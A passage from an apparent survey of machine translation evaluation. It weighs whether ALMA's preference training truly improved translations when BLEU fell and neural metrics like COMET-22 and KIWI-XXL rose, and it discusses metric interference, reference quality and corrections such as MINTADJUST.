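| Uhlig and colleagues, NVIDIA model | DPO in rounds, KIWI-22 | out of English | KIWI-22, COMET-22, BLEURT, BLEU | none (BLEU in Hindi) |
| Dragomir and colleagues, GemmaX2-9B | CPO, X-ALMA pairs | out of English | COMET-22 | BLEU |
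| | | into English | COMET-22 | BLEU, by 0.06 |
| | ARPO, X-ALMA pairs | out of English | COMET-22, BLEU | none |
| | | into English | COMET-22 | BLEU |
| | DPOP, X-ALMA pairs | both | COMET-22, BLEU | none |

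## The view that a falling lexical score is no loss

Xu and colleagues did not see ALMA-13B's loss of 4.84 BLEU points as damage. In an appendix passage headed "Stop Using BLEU", they argue that BLEU can still show whether a weak model works at all, but is less useful for strong models, which can phrase a good translation in many ways. In translation out of English, the trained model scores below GPT-3.5 on BLEU (27.03 against 28.99) but more than three points above it on COMET-22, which uses the same references (87.74 against 84.57).

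The argument for ignoring a fall in lexical score is that good translations often use different words from the reference and that many references are poor. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than for the second.

### What a paraphrase costs in BLEU

Suppose the reference reads "The minister resigned on Monday after weeks of public protest". One system outputs "After weeks of public demonstrations the minister stepped down on Monday", which means the same thing. Another outputs "The minister resigned on Monday before weeks of public protest", which reverses the order of events. The matches with the reference, ignoring capitalisation, are as follows.

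| Matches with the reference | Correct paraphrase | Wrong translation |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 8 of 11 | 9 of 10 |
| Runs of two words | 5 of 10 | 7 of 9 |
| Runs of three words | 2 of 9 | 5 of 8 |
| Runs of four words | 1 of 8 | 3 of 7 |
| BLEU | 31.7 | 65.8 |

The paraphrase loses 22 of its 38 possible matches because of two changes in vocabulary and one in word order. The wrong translation scores twice as high because only one of its words is wrong.

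So a translation can score lower on BLEU and be just as good, but the example can't show that this happened to ALMA. A fall this large over a whole test set means that training moved the output consistently away from the references, and either more paraphrasing or more errors could cause that.

Metrics that compare meaning can help to distinguish paraphrase from a change in meaning. BLEURT uses the same references as BLEU, yet it rose by about a point for translation out of English. It should have fallen if the translations had drifted from the references in meaning as well as in wording. The rise is the best evidence that much of the lost overlap was paraphrase. That evidence is weakest for Icelandic, where BLEU fell by 3.80 points and BLEURT rose by only 0.24, less than the 0.33 that normally corresponds to 60% agreement with human raters.

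The rise in BLEURT also casts some doubt on the claim about poor references. If the model had improved by moving away from bad references, its BLEURT score should have fallen too.

### BLEU's record against human raters

The broader case against BLEU is that it predicts human judgements badly. Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) subtitled their *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* "Stop Using BLEU". They paid professional translators and trained annotators to mark errors in translations from English into German and Russian and from Chinese into English. They then compared each metric with these ratings in 201 settings, which differed in language, type of text, correlation measure and whether the metric ranked whole systems or single segments. A metric's final score was its weighted average rank, with 1 the best possible.

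COMET-22 averaged 1.32 and BLEURT 1.91. A reference-free QE entry from the CometKiwi team scored 2.70. chrF averaged 4.70 and BLEU 5.31, the worst of the 13 metrics that use a reference. The neural metrics did better on all four types of text: news, social media, conversation and e-commerce.

If BLEU and COMET-22 disagree about two ordinary systems, COMET-22 is therefore more likely to be right. The ranking is a weaker guide when one of the systems has been optimised for a neural metric. Freitag and colleagues ran a small test of this by using different metrics for MBR decoding on the same kind of baseline model. For German, raters gave the BLEU-selected translations an error score of 0.96 per segment, compared with 1.08 for an earlier version of COMET and 1.11 for BLEURT. BLEU also did better than COMET for Russian, but it did worst of the three for Chinese into English.

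### The Czech–English anomaly

Xu and colleagues present one result as a particularly clear failure of BLEU. In Czech-to-English translation, the WMT competition winner scored 64.14 BLEU, about 17 points above GPT-4 and 20 above ALMA-13B-R, but it scored slightly lower than both on all three QE metrics.

| Czech to English | BLEU | COMET-22 | KIWI-22 | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
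| WMT winner | 64.14 | 89.00 | 82.47 | 82.53 | 85.65 |
| GPT-4 | 46.86 | 87.26 | 82.52 | 83.55 | 88.48 |
| ALMA-13B-R | 44.39 | 86.85 | 82.63 | 83.75 | 88.03 |

They suspect that the winner had trained on text closely related to the test set, and so reproduced the wording of the references without translating better. Alternatively, the human translator may have worked from a similar machine translation. Either would make the BLEU lead largely meaningless.

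The Czech–English anomaly is a less useful guide to ALMA's drop in BLEU. COMET-22 also scored the winner highest, 1.74 points above GPT-4, so the disagreement was between metrics that use a reference and metrics that don't, rather than between lexical and neural metrics. For ALMA, COMET-22 rose while BLEU fell. The Czech–English result also compares systems from different teams, and BLEU differences between such systems mean less.

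### How good the references are

The claim about poor references starts from FLORES, the human-translated sentences that supplied ALMA's preference pairs. The table shows Xu and colleagues' average scores for the references and for the translations by ALMA-13B-LoRA and GPT-4, along with the share of sentences in which each model's translation scored higher than the reference.

| FLORES | KIWI-XXL | Scored above reference | XCOMET | Scored above reference |
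|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English: reference | 85.31 | | 88.82 | |
| Into English: ALMA | 88.33 | 73% | 92.68 | 60% |
| Into English: GPT-4 | 89.21 | 79% | 94.66 | 54% |
| Out of English: reference | 87.85 | | 94.42 | |
| Out of English: ALMA | 85.62 | 42% | 93.07 | 35% |
| Out of English: GPT-4 | 87.30 | 49% | 94.21 | 38% |

Both models scored much higher than the references when translating into English. Out of English, the references scored higher than both models on average, and much higher than ALMA. Xu and colleagues stress that around 40% of the machine translations still scored higher than the reference. But scores for single sentences are noisy, so many translations would do so even if the references were better overall.

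If poor references had caused the drop in BLEU, the drop should have been largest for translation into English, where the references scored worst, but BLEU barely changed there.

The way FLORES was made probably explains much of the difference between directions. Professional translators translated English sentences into the other languages. When researchers use FLORES to test translation into English, the "reference" is the original text and the "source" is a human translation of it. Any change the translator made then counts against the original when it is judged as a translation of the source.

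Xu and colleagues' example of a bad reference shows this happening. According to the Chinese sentence, Martelly has been selected for Haiti's electoral council, the CEP, for the fifth time in four years. The reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", while the ALMA and GPT-4 translations both include his selection and the council's full name. Michel Martelly was the president of Haiti, and the English sentence is about the fifth council of his presidency. The mistake is in the Chinese, which both models translated faithfully. Their versions deserve higher QE scores than the reference as translations of that source, but the example is not evidence that the reference translators were careless.

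On the WMT test sets, where the references are translations in both directions, the gap into English is 1.40 points on KIWI-XXL (80.10 for the references and 81.50 for ALMA), compared with 3.02 on FLORES. Out of English, the references score 83.47 and untrained ALMA scores 82.66.

After CPO, ALMA scored 85.74 on KIWI-XXL when translating out of English, well above the references. A defender could argue that the model had overtaken the human translators and that its BLEU score fell for that reason. But KIWI-XXL helped to choose the training pairs, so the comparison with the references relies on a metric that the training optimised. The trained model also scores higher than the references on KIWI-22, by 83.34 to 82.05, but that metric comes from the same family.

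The professional ratings collected by Freitag and colleagues are a more independent assessment of the WMT22 references. The figures are average error scores per segment, so lower is better.

| Direction | Reference A | Reference B | Best machine system |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| English to Russian | 1.13 | none | 1.37 |
| Chinese to English | 1.22 | 2.00 | 2.47 |

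Four of the five references beat every machine system. The exception was the second German reference, which Freitag and colleagues checked and confirmed to contain errors. The Russian reference won overall, but on e-commerce texts its error score was more than twice that of the best system (1.95 against 0.90). References do contain mistakes, but for these three directions the raters usually found fewer in them than in the machine translations of 2022. The raters did not assess GPT-4 or ALMA.

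Unlike the raters, KIWI-XXL scores the machine translation above the Russian reference. Xu and colleagues report 84.62 for the reference and 87.01 for the WMT winner. The raters covered only about two thirds of the test set, which may account for some of the disagreement. Freitag and colleagues found that most metrics agreed less well with raters when the ranking included human translations. A QE score is therefore weak evidence that a machine has beaten a human translator.

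### Two checks against gaming

Xu and colleagues rebuilt the preference pairs using either KIWI-XXL or XCOMET alone. Scores on each metric rose almost as much with pairs selected using the other metric as with pairs selected using the metric itself. For translation out of English, the score on KIWI-22, which they did not use to select pairs, rose from 82.48 to 83.31 with the KIWI-XXL pairs and to 83.09 with the XCOMET pairs.

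This makes it unlikely that the model was exploiting a quirk found in only one of the two metrics. But the metrics are closely related, and the check can't detect a quirk they share, so Xu and colleagues added BLEURT at the suggestion of the team behind COMET. The rise in the BLEURT score is harder to dismiss, although BLEURT may still share some of their biases.

### The argument from the failure of SFT and DPO

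Xu and colleagues also argue that it is hard to raise a metric without improving the translations. They trained the same model on the same preference data with plain SFT and with DPO, and report that both could even lower the optimised metrics. They reason that if those methods could not gain from metric bias, CPO probably did not either. Their full results, which include a version of DPO with CPO's SFT term added, are less favourable to the argument.

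| Training of ALMA-13B | KIWI-XXL, out of English | XCOMET, out of English | KIWI-XXL, into English | XCOMET, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| SFT | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| DPO with SFT term | 84.74 | 93.53 | 82.42 | 89.05 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

SFT failed only out of English. Into English it raised both optimised metrics, and its XCOMET gain of 1.66 points was 70% of CPO's.

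Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not reproduce the failure out of English either. SFT on translations chosen by a neural metric raised scores on that metric in both directions and on both test sets. The out-of-English gains on WMT23 were 0.88 points for XCOMET and 1.13 for KIWI-XXL, larger than those on WMT22. The two studies scored the pairs slightly differently, and Xu and colleagues also added about a thousand pairs labelled by people. The effects of SFT out of English are small in both studies, so these differences could determine whether the score rises or falls.

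DPO's failure doesn't show that the metrics are hard to exploit. With the SFT term, DPO achieved two thirds of CPO's KIWI-XXL gain when translating out of English and almost all of it when translating into English. Xu and colleagues conclude that plain DPO lacked a term to keep the model close to the chosen translations. Uhlig and colleagues later raised KIWI-22 scores with repeated rounds of DPO alone.

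The inference would be weak even if SFT and DPO had failed everywhere. A method that can't raise a score may be poor at optimising it, and we can't learn from its failure how a more effective method succeeds. CPO's gain could come from better translations, metric bias or both.

### Whether references still help

Xu and colleagues recommend evaluating with QE metrics to avoid the problems of poor references. The most recent large WMT comparison gives that advice little support. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested metrics on 16 language pairs, 14 of which had references. Their system-level measure is higher when a metric separates two systems as confidently as human raters do. Their segment-level measure shows how often a metric orders translations of the same passage correctly, including ties. Both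 measures have a maximum of 1.

Some of the translation systems had been tuned to automatic metrics, so Lavie and colleagues repeated the system-level test without those that probably had been. The table shows averages over the 14 pairs with references. MetricX-25 is a newer version of MetricX, and TASER prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to grade translations.

| Metric | Uses reference | System level, all systems | System level, without tuned systems | Segment level |
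|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | yes | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| KIWI-22 | no | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |
| MetricX-25 | yes | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | no | 0.681 | 0.747 | 0.524 |
| TASER | yes | 0.846 | 0.840 | 0.549 |
| TASER | no | 0.833 | 0.836 | 0.499 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |

BLEU and chrF did better than COMET-22 and far better than KIWI-22, the reverse of the 2022 ranking. COMET-22 trailed BLEU at the system level only because of the tuned systems. Removing those systems also shrank the advantage MetricX-25 got from having a reference, from 0.046 to 0.002. A reference therefore helped this metric most with systems tuned to metrics, as ALMA-13B-R is. References are not essential, though, since GPT-4.1 had the best system-level score without one.

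The same study supports part of the complaint about poor references, using human ratings of the references instead of QE scores. The system-level scores of BLEU and chrF were about 0.15 lower for language pairs whose reference ranked in the middle of the field than for pairs whose reference ranked alone at the top. COMET-22's score was only 0.04 lower. English to Russian and English to Chinese were among the pairs with weak references, while English to Icelandic had a strong one. Reference quality varies between test sets as well as languages, since the Russian reference of 2022 had beaten every machine system.

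Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the older metrics surprising and say it needs more analysis. They deliberately chose difficult texts, with segments as long as paragraphs, and some systems answered in the wrong language, dialect or script. None of these conditions closely resembles those of the ALMA test.

They also estimated how large a score difference must be for an 80% chance that human raters see a significant difference between two systems. The thresholds were 3.0 points for BLEU and, on a scale of 0 to 100, 1.7 for COMET-22 and 4.8 for KIWI-22. ALMA's BLEU loss of 4.84 exceeds its threshold, whereas the gains of 0.74 on COMET-22 and 0.86 on KIWI-22 are far below theirs. These thresholds come from comparisons between many unrelated systems, some of them tuned to metrics, and may be too strict for two versions of one model. Both gains were large enough to be convincing by the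 earlier estimates from Kocmi and colleagues.

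## The view that the optimised metric and its relatives overstate the gain

The rise in ALMA's neural scores may overstate its real gain, because ALMA learned to imitate translations chosen by their KIWI-XXL and XCOMET scores. Those two scores could have risen even if the model had learned only the features that the metrics score highly, and related metrics could have risen for the same reason. Gehrmann relates the problem to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, trust the rise in the neural scores and explain the fall in BLEU as rewording. Even if the neural metrics do overstate the gain, it need not be zero, and BLEU need not measure its size accurately.

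### Direct and indirect interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the problem metric interference and define it formally. Normally a metric M scores the output h(x) that a model h produces for a source x, with or without a reference r:

score = M(x, h(x), r)

The output does not depend on M. Under interference it depends on a metric M′, which is either M itself or a metric with similar biases:

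score = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

Interference is direct when a system uses the metric to choose among finished translations, as in MBR decoding. It is indirect when the metric has influenced the model's weights, as in data filtering and preference optimisation. Pombal and colleagues expect direct interference to distort scores more, which is plausible because a trained model has to generalise to new sentences from data selected with the metric.

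The usual precaution is to evaluate with a different metric, but this can fail when the two metrics make similar errors. Suppose a model produces 20 equally good translations of a sentence, and a metric's scores for them differ only by normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be on average 1.87 points above the mean, so picking that translation raises the score without improving quality. A second metric with independent errors will show no gain on average. If its errors have the same spread but correlate with the first metric's at 0.7, it will show an average gain of 0.7 × 1.87, or 1.31 points, and seem to confirm an improvement.

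A related metric overstates the gain only if it shares errors with the optimised metric. The overall correlation between two metrics is a poor guide to the errors they share, because two perfect metrics would also correlate. On Pombal and colleagues' English-to-Chinese data, COMET-22 correlates more strongly with chrF (0.67) than with KIWI-22 (0.56), probably because COMET-22 and chrF both use the reference.

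### Selecting translations with COMET-22

To measure direct interference, Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 translations of each sentence in the WMT23 test set from Tower-v2-7B, a translation LLM from Unbabel. They ran MBR decoding with each of four metrics and compared the results with greedy decoding. These English-to-Chinese scores use the reference-based versions of XCOMET and MetricX.

| Selection by | COMET-22 | BLEURT | KIWI-22 | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF | BLEU |
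|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET-22 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 86.76 | 1.42 | 43.45 | 43.97 |
| BLEU | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 86.82 | 1.43 | 42.99 | 44.34 |

Selecting outputs with COMET-22 raised the COMET-22 score by 1.16 points, a gain that would normally mean more than 90% agreement with human raters, but lowered chrF by 3.48. Lexical and neural scores can therefore move in opposite directions without any training, because a neural metric chose the output.

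The conclusion also depends on which held-out metric is used. KIWI-22, XCOMET and MetricX all improved and would have seemed to confirm the gain, whereas BLEURT fell by 0.34. The BLEURT drop is not robust, however. BLEURT stayed level with 50 candidates instead of 20, or with the 70-billion-parameter Tower-v2, and it rose by 0.15 to 0.99 in the other three directions (English to German, German to English and Chinese to English). In all three, chrF fell again, by 0.93 to 1.25 points.

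Pombal and colleagues then compared scores sentence by sentence. Their baseline was an improvement that involved no metric, the step from the 7-billion to the 70-billion model, both with greedy decoding. COMET-22 and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of the sentences. When the improvement came from COMET-22 selection instead, the two metrics agreed for about 63% of the sentences, and for about 33% COMET-22 rose and chrF did not. A minority of sentences therefore drove the conflict between the averages. The selection also distorted the sizes of the changes, as COMET-22 rose by almost 2 points on average even where chrF did not change.

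Selection with BLEURT produced a similar but weaker distortion in the COMET-22 scores, although COMET-22 had played no part in the selection.

A better translation can differ from the reference, so a COMET-22 gain that chrF does not share may still be real. Pombal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with human scores from WMT24 for English to Chinese. They compared GPT-4 and Tower-v2-70B with COMET-22 selection against four other systems. Of the six, only the Tower system had used COMET. Relative to the human scores, COMET-22 again overstated the Tower system's advantage. The same system had come first in every WMT24 language pair on automatic metrics, but not with human raters. However, the analysis covers only one language direction, and GPT-4 and Tower differ in more than their use of COMET.

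The same problem occurred with LLMs that grade translations. For Chinese to English, selecting translations with Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter judge, raised their Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET-22 from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Selecting with a second judge, InstructScore, also improved the InstructScore result while lowering COMET-22 and chrF. Translations selected with either judge also scored slightly higher on the other.

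### How far the inflation spreads

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) ran a larger version of this test in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They sampled 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro in 14 language directions and selected among them with many different metrics. For KIWI-XXL, they used reranking instead of MBR decoding. Here are some of the average scores.

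| Selection by | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET | KIWI-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| KIWI-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 76.7 | 51.7 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 78.6 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 53.2 |
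| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

On every metric, the translations selected with that metric scored highest. The gains carried over most to closely related metrics. For example, selecting with KIWI-XXL raised XCOMET by 4.3 points but left COMET-22 unchanged and lowered BLEURT by 0.6.

After its preference training, by contrast, ALMA also gained on COMET-22 and BLEURT when translating out of English. If it had learned only the biases that KIWI-XXL and XCOMET share, scores on COMET-22 and BLEURT should have stayed flat or fallen, as they did here. The comparison is rough, because ALMA was a weaker model with more room for real improvement, but it counts against interference as the whole explanation.

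Kovacs and colleagues also had raters mark the errors in 400 sentences for each of six language directions. Selecting translations with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, and in four cases, including MetricX for Chinese to English, it was significantly worse. Translations selected with the QE version of MetricX scored higher than greedy ones on XCOMET, KIWI-22 and KIWI-XXL, but the raters judged them worse overall.

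Earlier studies found that raters preferred MBR output. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the benefit used to come from better fluency, which modern LLMs already have. In their data, single-metric selection generally improved fluency in the high-resource languages but hurt accuracy in most translation directions.

Selection did better in a more recent human evaluation. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, used KIWI-22 to pick the best of 1,024 English-to-Japanese translations from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. On a scale of 0 to 100, human scores rose from 44.66 to 67.42 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 69.42 to 74.58 for the 72-billion-parameter one. However, the baseline was a single random sample, which is often worse than greedy output, so much of the gain may have come from avoiding bad samples.

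### Choosing among good translations

Metrics can detect bad translations much more easily than they can rank good ones. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, scored about 80,000 candidate translations with MetricX, XCOMET and KIWI-XL, a 3.5-billion-parameter sibling of KIWI-XXL. The three metrics' scores were closely correlated (0.79 to 0.87), mainly because all three separated usable translations from broken ones.

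To test the metrics on good translations, Kanojia and colleagues took the best-rated translation of each of 1,409 paragraphs from WMT25. In this sample, the correlation with human scores was 0.495 for MetricX, 0.166 for XCOMET and 0.071 for KIWI-XL. Low correlations are partly inevitable here because nearly all the human scores are high.

Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested more directly how well different methods rank rival translations. They drew eight translations of each WMT25 source text and compared each method's ranking with the human one. KIWI-XXL was the best of the conventional metrics, but its Kendall's tau was only 0.05 for English to Chinese and 0.09 for English to Russian. LLM judges that compared two translations at a time reached 0.23 and 0.31.

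ALMA's preference pairs also required choosing among good translations, so metric error could often determine which one the model learned to prefer. Random errors would mostly weaken the training signal, while systematic errors would teach the model a bias.

The LLM judges are more accurate, but using them does not remove interference. Wu and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to select their WMT26 translations, so it can no longer evaluate them independently.

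### Errors that neural metrics barely register

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, exposed biases in two predecessors of COMET-22 by using them to select translations. They trained models to translate between English and German, sampled 100 translations of each sentence and selected one with each metric. In one example, a musician named Green left his band in 1970, according to both the source and the reference. The translation selected with chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words, kept the year, but the one selected with COMET gave it as 1980.

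In a manual check, 4.4% of numbers were wrong with BLEU and 4.6% with chrF++, compared with 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with a 2021 version trained on MQM ratings. Names were also translated less accurately with COMET.

They also made small changes to a human translation and measured how far its average score against the 100 samples dropped. For English to German, replacing one digit in a number lowered the score by 0.011 on the 2020 COMET scale. Replacing one letter in an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.180, about 16 times as much, although a wrong digit usually damages the meaning more. To check whether poor samples caused this difference, they repeated the test on the model's ordinary output, with two human translations in place of the samples. The drops were then 0.019 and 0.295, which is nearly the same ratio.

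Amrhein and Sennrich then retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples that contained wrong numbers or names and had lower scores. This reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The retrained versions agreed with human system rankings almost exactly as well as the original, with correlations differing by at most 0.006 on average. The standard test of a metric, agreement with human raters on ordinary system output, therefore barely detects this weakness. Such errors are rare in ordinary output, but selection and training can make them more common.

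More recent metrics still give names less weight than chrF does. *REBEAL* (2026) describes an experiment that ranked nine translation systems after swapping the names in the references for wrong ones. The order of 8 of the 36 system pairs flipped under chrF, but only 2 or 3 under XCOMET and MetricX. Low sensitivity to names makes a metric more robust to errors in the reference, but also worse at penalising wrong names in a translation.

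Metrics from different developers can share a mistake. In one of Kovacs and colleagues' examples, a seller says that an order has not gone out yet and can ship in the afternoon. MBR decoding with MetricX and with XCOMET selected a translation that says the seller does not have the item in stock. A human rater marked a severe accuracy error, but MetricX, where lower is better, gave it 0.26 and the correct greedy translation 0.66. KIWI-XXL and COMET-22 both scored the greedy translation higher.

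Neural metrics can all fail to penalise words in the wrong language. When Tan and colleagues selected English-to-Icelandic translations with KIWI-22, every neural metric they reported rose steadily with the number of candidates. BLEU and chrF++ dropped sharply for all but the largest model, because the selected texts often mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. Training can also exploit metric failures. *Mending the Holes* (2026) documents failures of MetricX that led to reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

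### Combining several metrics

If metrics make different mistakes, combining them should cancel some of the bias. Kovacs and colleagues ranked all 128 candidates under each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. In the human evaluation, the best combination used neural and lexical metrics but not XCOMET or the KIWI models, whose licences forbid commercial use. It was significantly better than greedy decoding overall and was the top system in five of the six directions.

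An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members make. Kanojia and colleagues selected translations for 3,277 documents by averaging the ranks from MetricX and KIWI-XL. A language identifier flagged 154 of them as being in the wrong language, such as Russian instead of Kazakh. Nine of these were false alarms that confused Indonesian with Malay. When MetricX alone selected the translations, 162 were flagged, so adding KIWI-XL made little difference. Subtracting a penalty based on the identifier's confidence, however, reduced the number to zero.

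The organisers of WMT evaluate systems with an ensemble of metrics called AutoRank, which Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. For most language pairs it includes MetricX, XCOMET, KIWI-XL and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A. To put the metrics on a common scale and limit the effect of very bad systems, the organisers take each system's score on a metric, subtract the median of all systems and divide the result by the difference between the best score and the 25th percentile. They then average the five values with equal weights and convert the result to a scale on which 1 is best.

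The trained metrics make up three of the five votes and often agree with one another. For English to Egyptian Arabic, a 7-billion-parameter system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first with the best scores on all three. The LLM judge, GPT-4.1, gave it 75.0 and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.5, but Gemini finished eighth in the combined ranking. The automatic scores don't show whether the trained metrics or the judge was more accurate. The organisers warn that systems optimised for these metrics may have inflated scores, and that some participants had used the LLM judging method itself as a reward.

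### MINTADJUST and soft pairwise accuracy

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MINTADJUST, instead of a plain average. It estimates the score that the interfering metric would have given without interference. To correct COMET-22, they begin with translations that no metric has influenced, such as Tower-v2's greedy output, and score them with COMET-22, chrF, KIWI-22, XCOMET and MetricX. They train a random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,000 small decision trees, to predict a sentence's COMET-22 score from the other four scores. For every system evaluated, including the one with interference, they then average the predicted COMET-22 scores instead of the actual ones. This removes any part of a COMET-22 gain that is not reflected in the other four metrics. The method needs no human ratings, but any inflation in the other four scores remains in the prediction.

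They evaluated the method with soft pairwise accuracy, which Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, introduced and WMT adopted the same year. Plain pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric and human raters rank alike, ignores confidence, so a lucky guess between two nearly equal systems earns full credit. The soft version compares p-values:

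SPA = average over all system pairs of 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

To find a p-value, Thompson and colleagues randomly swap the two systems' scores on individual sentences, repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means the first system is clearly better, near 0.5 that the two are indistinguishable, and near 1 that the second is clearly better. If the human p-value is 0.01 and the metric's is 0.40, both favour the first system, but the pair scores only 0.61. A metric that reported a tie for every pair would always score at least 0.5.

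Pombal and colleagues applied this to WMT24 in 11 language directions, using only the system pairs that included Tower-v2 with COMET-22 selection. The last column covers only its comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Metric | All pairs | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| COMET-22 (interfering) | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
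| KIWI-22 | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

None of the held-out metrics beat COMET-22, so switching to one of them would not have helped. MINTADJUST barely improved on COMET-22. Over all pairs, it did better in seven translation directions, but a large loss for English to Ukrainian cancelled the gains. Against the strong systems, about 60% of its small average advantage comes from Japanese to Chinese, where it raised the score from 0.218 to 0.266. Both scores are far below the 0.5 that a metric could get by scoring every pair as a tie.

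In the variants that Pombal and colleagues tried, the choice of inputs seems to matter more than the correction. With only reference-based metrics as inputs, MINTADJUST reached 0.8512 over all pairs, and a simple sentence-level average of the same kind of metrics reached 0.8457. These figures may be optimistic because Pombal and colleagues compared the variants on the test data.

chrF's poor average hides extreme results. Against the strong systems, it scored 0.02 for English to Czech and 0.04 for English to Russian, but it beat every neural metric in four of the 11 directions, with 0.998 for English to Icelandic and 0.788 for Japanese to Chinese. In several directions the scores of chrF and KIWI-22 add up to almost exactly 1, as they would if the two metrics gave opposite and fully confident verdicts on every pair. The neural metrics apparently favoured Tower almost regardless of the direction,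 while chrF favoured its rivals. Either side was right when the human raters happened to agree with it, and neither could separate the real gains from the inflated ones.

### From selecting outputs to training models

The evidence for indirect interference is weaker. Pombal and colleagues tested it by filtering training data. They drew sets of 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, one at random and one with each of three QE metrics, and trained Gemma-2B on each set. For English to Chinese, the model trained on each metric's selection scored highest on that metric. But lexical and neural scores usually rose together. Compared with random selection, filtering with KIWI-22 raised KIWI-22 from 67.79 to 72.99, COMET-22 from 76.78 to 79.28 and chrF from 24.36 to 26.57.

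In the other directions, even the bias of each metric towards the model trained on its own selection mostly disappeared. For German to English and Chinese to English, the model trained on data selected with KIWI-22 scored best on all nine metrics, including the XCOMET and MetricX versions used to select the other models' training data. Filtering mainly removes bad training examples, which should improve scores on any sensible metric.

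Unlike filtering, preference optimisation teaches the model to prefer one usable translation to another. Pombal and colleagues left it to future work, citing a lack of the human ratings such a study would need. Kovacs and colleagues thought DPO might suffer less from metric bias than MBR decoding, but they did not test this either. The CPO results of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues are at least consistent with some interference, since the KIWI-XXL pairs raised KIWI-XXL far more than XCOMET in translation out of English.

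Reinforcement learning is a closer comparison than filtering. Tan and colleagues reproduced a published method, MT-Zero-R1, which trains Qwen2.5 models with KIWI-XL as the reward. They scored the trained models' English-to-Chinese translations alongside single samples from the untuned models. ReMedy is another recent neural metric.

| Model | BLEU | chrF++ | ReMedy | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET |
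|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untuned | 30.4 | 26.3 | 62.55 | 3.50 | 70.94 |
| 3B, KIWI-XL reward | 22.9 | 20.3 | 60.61 | 3.97 | 69.79 |
| 3B, KIWI-XL and BLEU reward | 34.3 | 28.1 | 61.95 | 3.50 | 71.98 |
| 7B, untuned | 35.2 | 29.7 | 64.59 | 3.10 | 73.62 |
| 7B, KIWI-XL reward | 27.8 | 24.0 | 66.36 | 2.43 | 78.01 |
| 72B, untuned | 40.6 | 34.0 | 67.33 | 2.53 | 77.33 |

The tuned 7-billion-parameter model shows the same conflict as ALMA, but more strongly. It lost 7.4 BLEU points but improved on all three neural metrics, and it scored better than a model ten times its size on XCOMET and MetricX. Human raters did not evaluate these outputs, so it is unknown how much of the gain is real. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the same reward made all five scores worse, whereas adding BLEU to the reward raised both lexical scores and XCOMET. The conflict therefore depends on the training setup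 as well as the metric being optimised.

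## The view that the training recipe causes the disagreement

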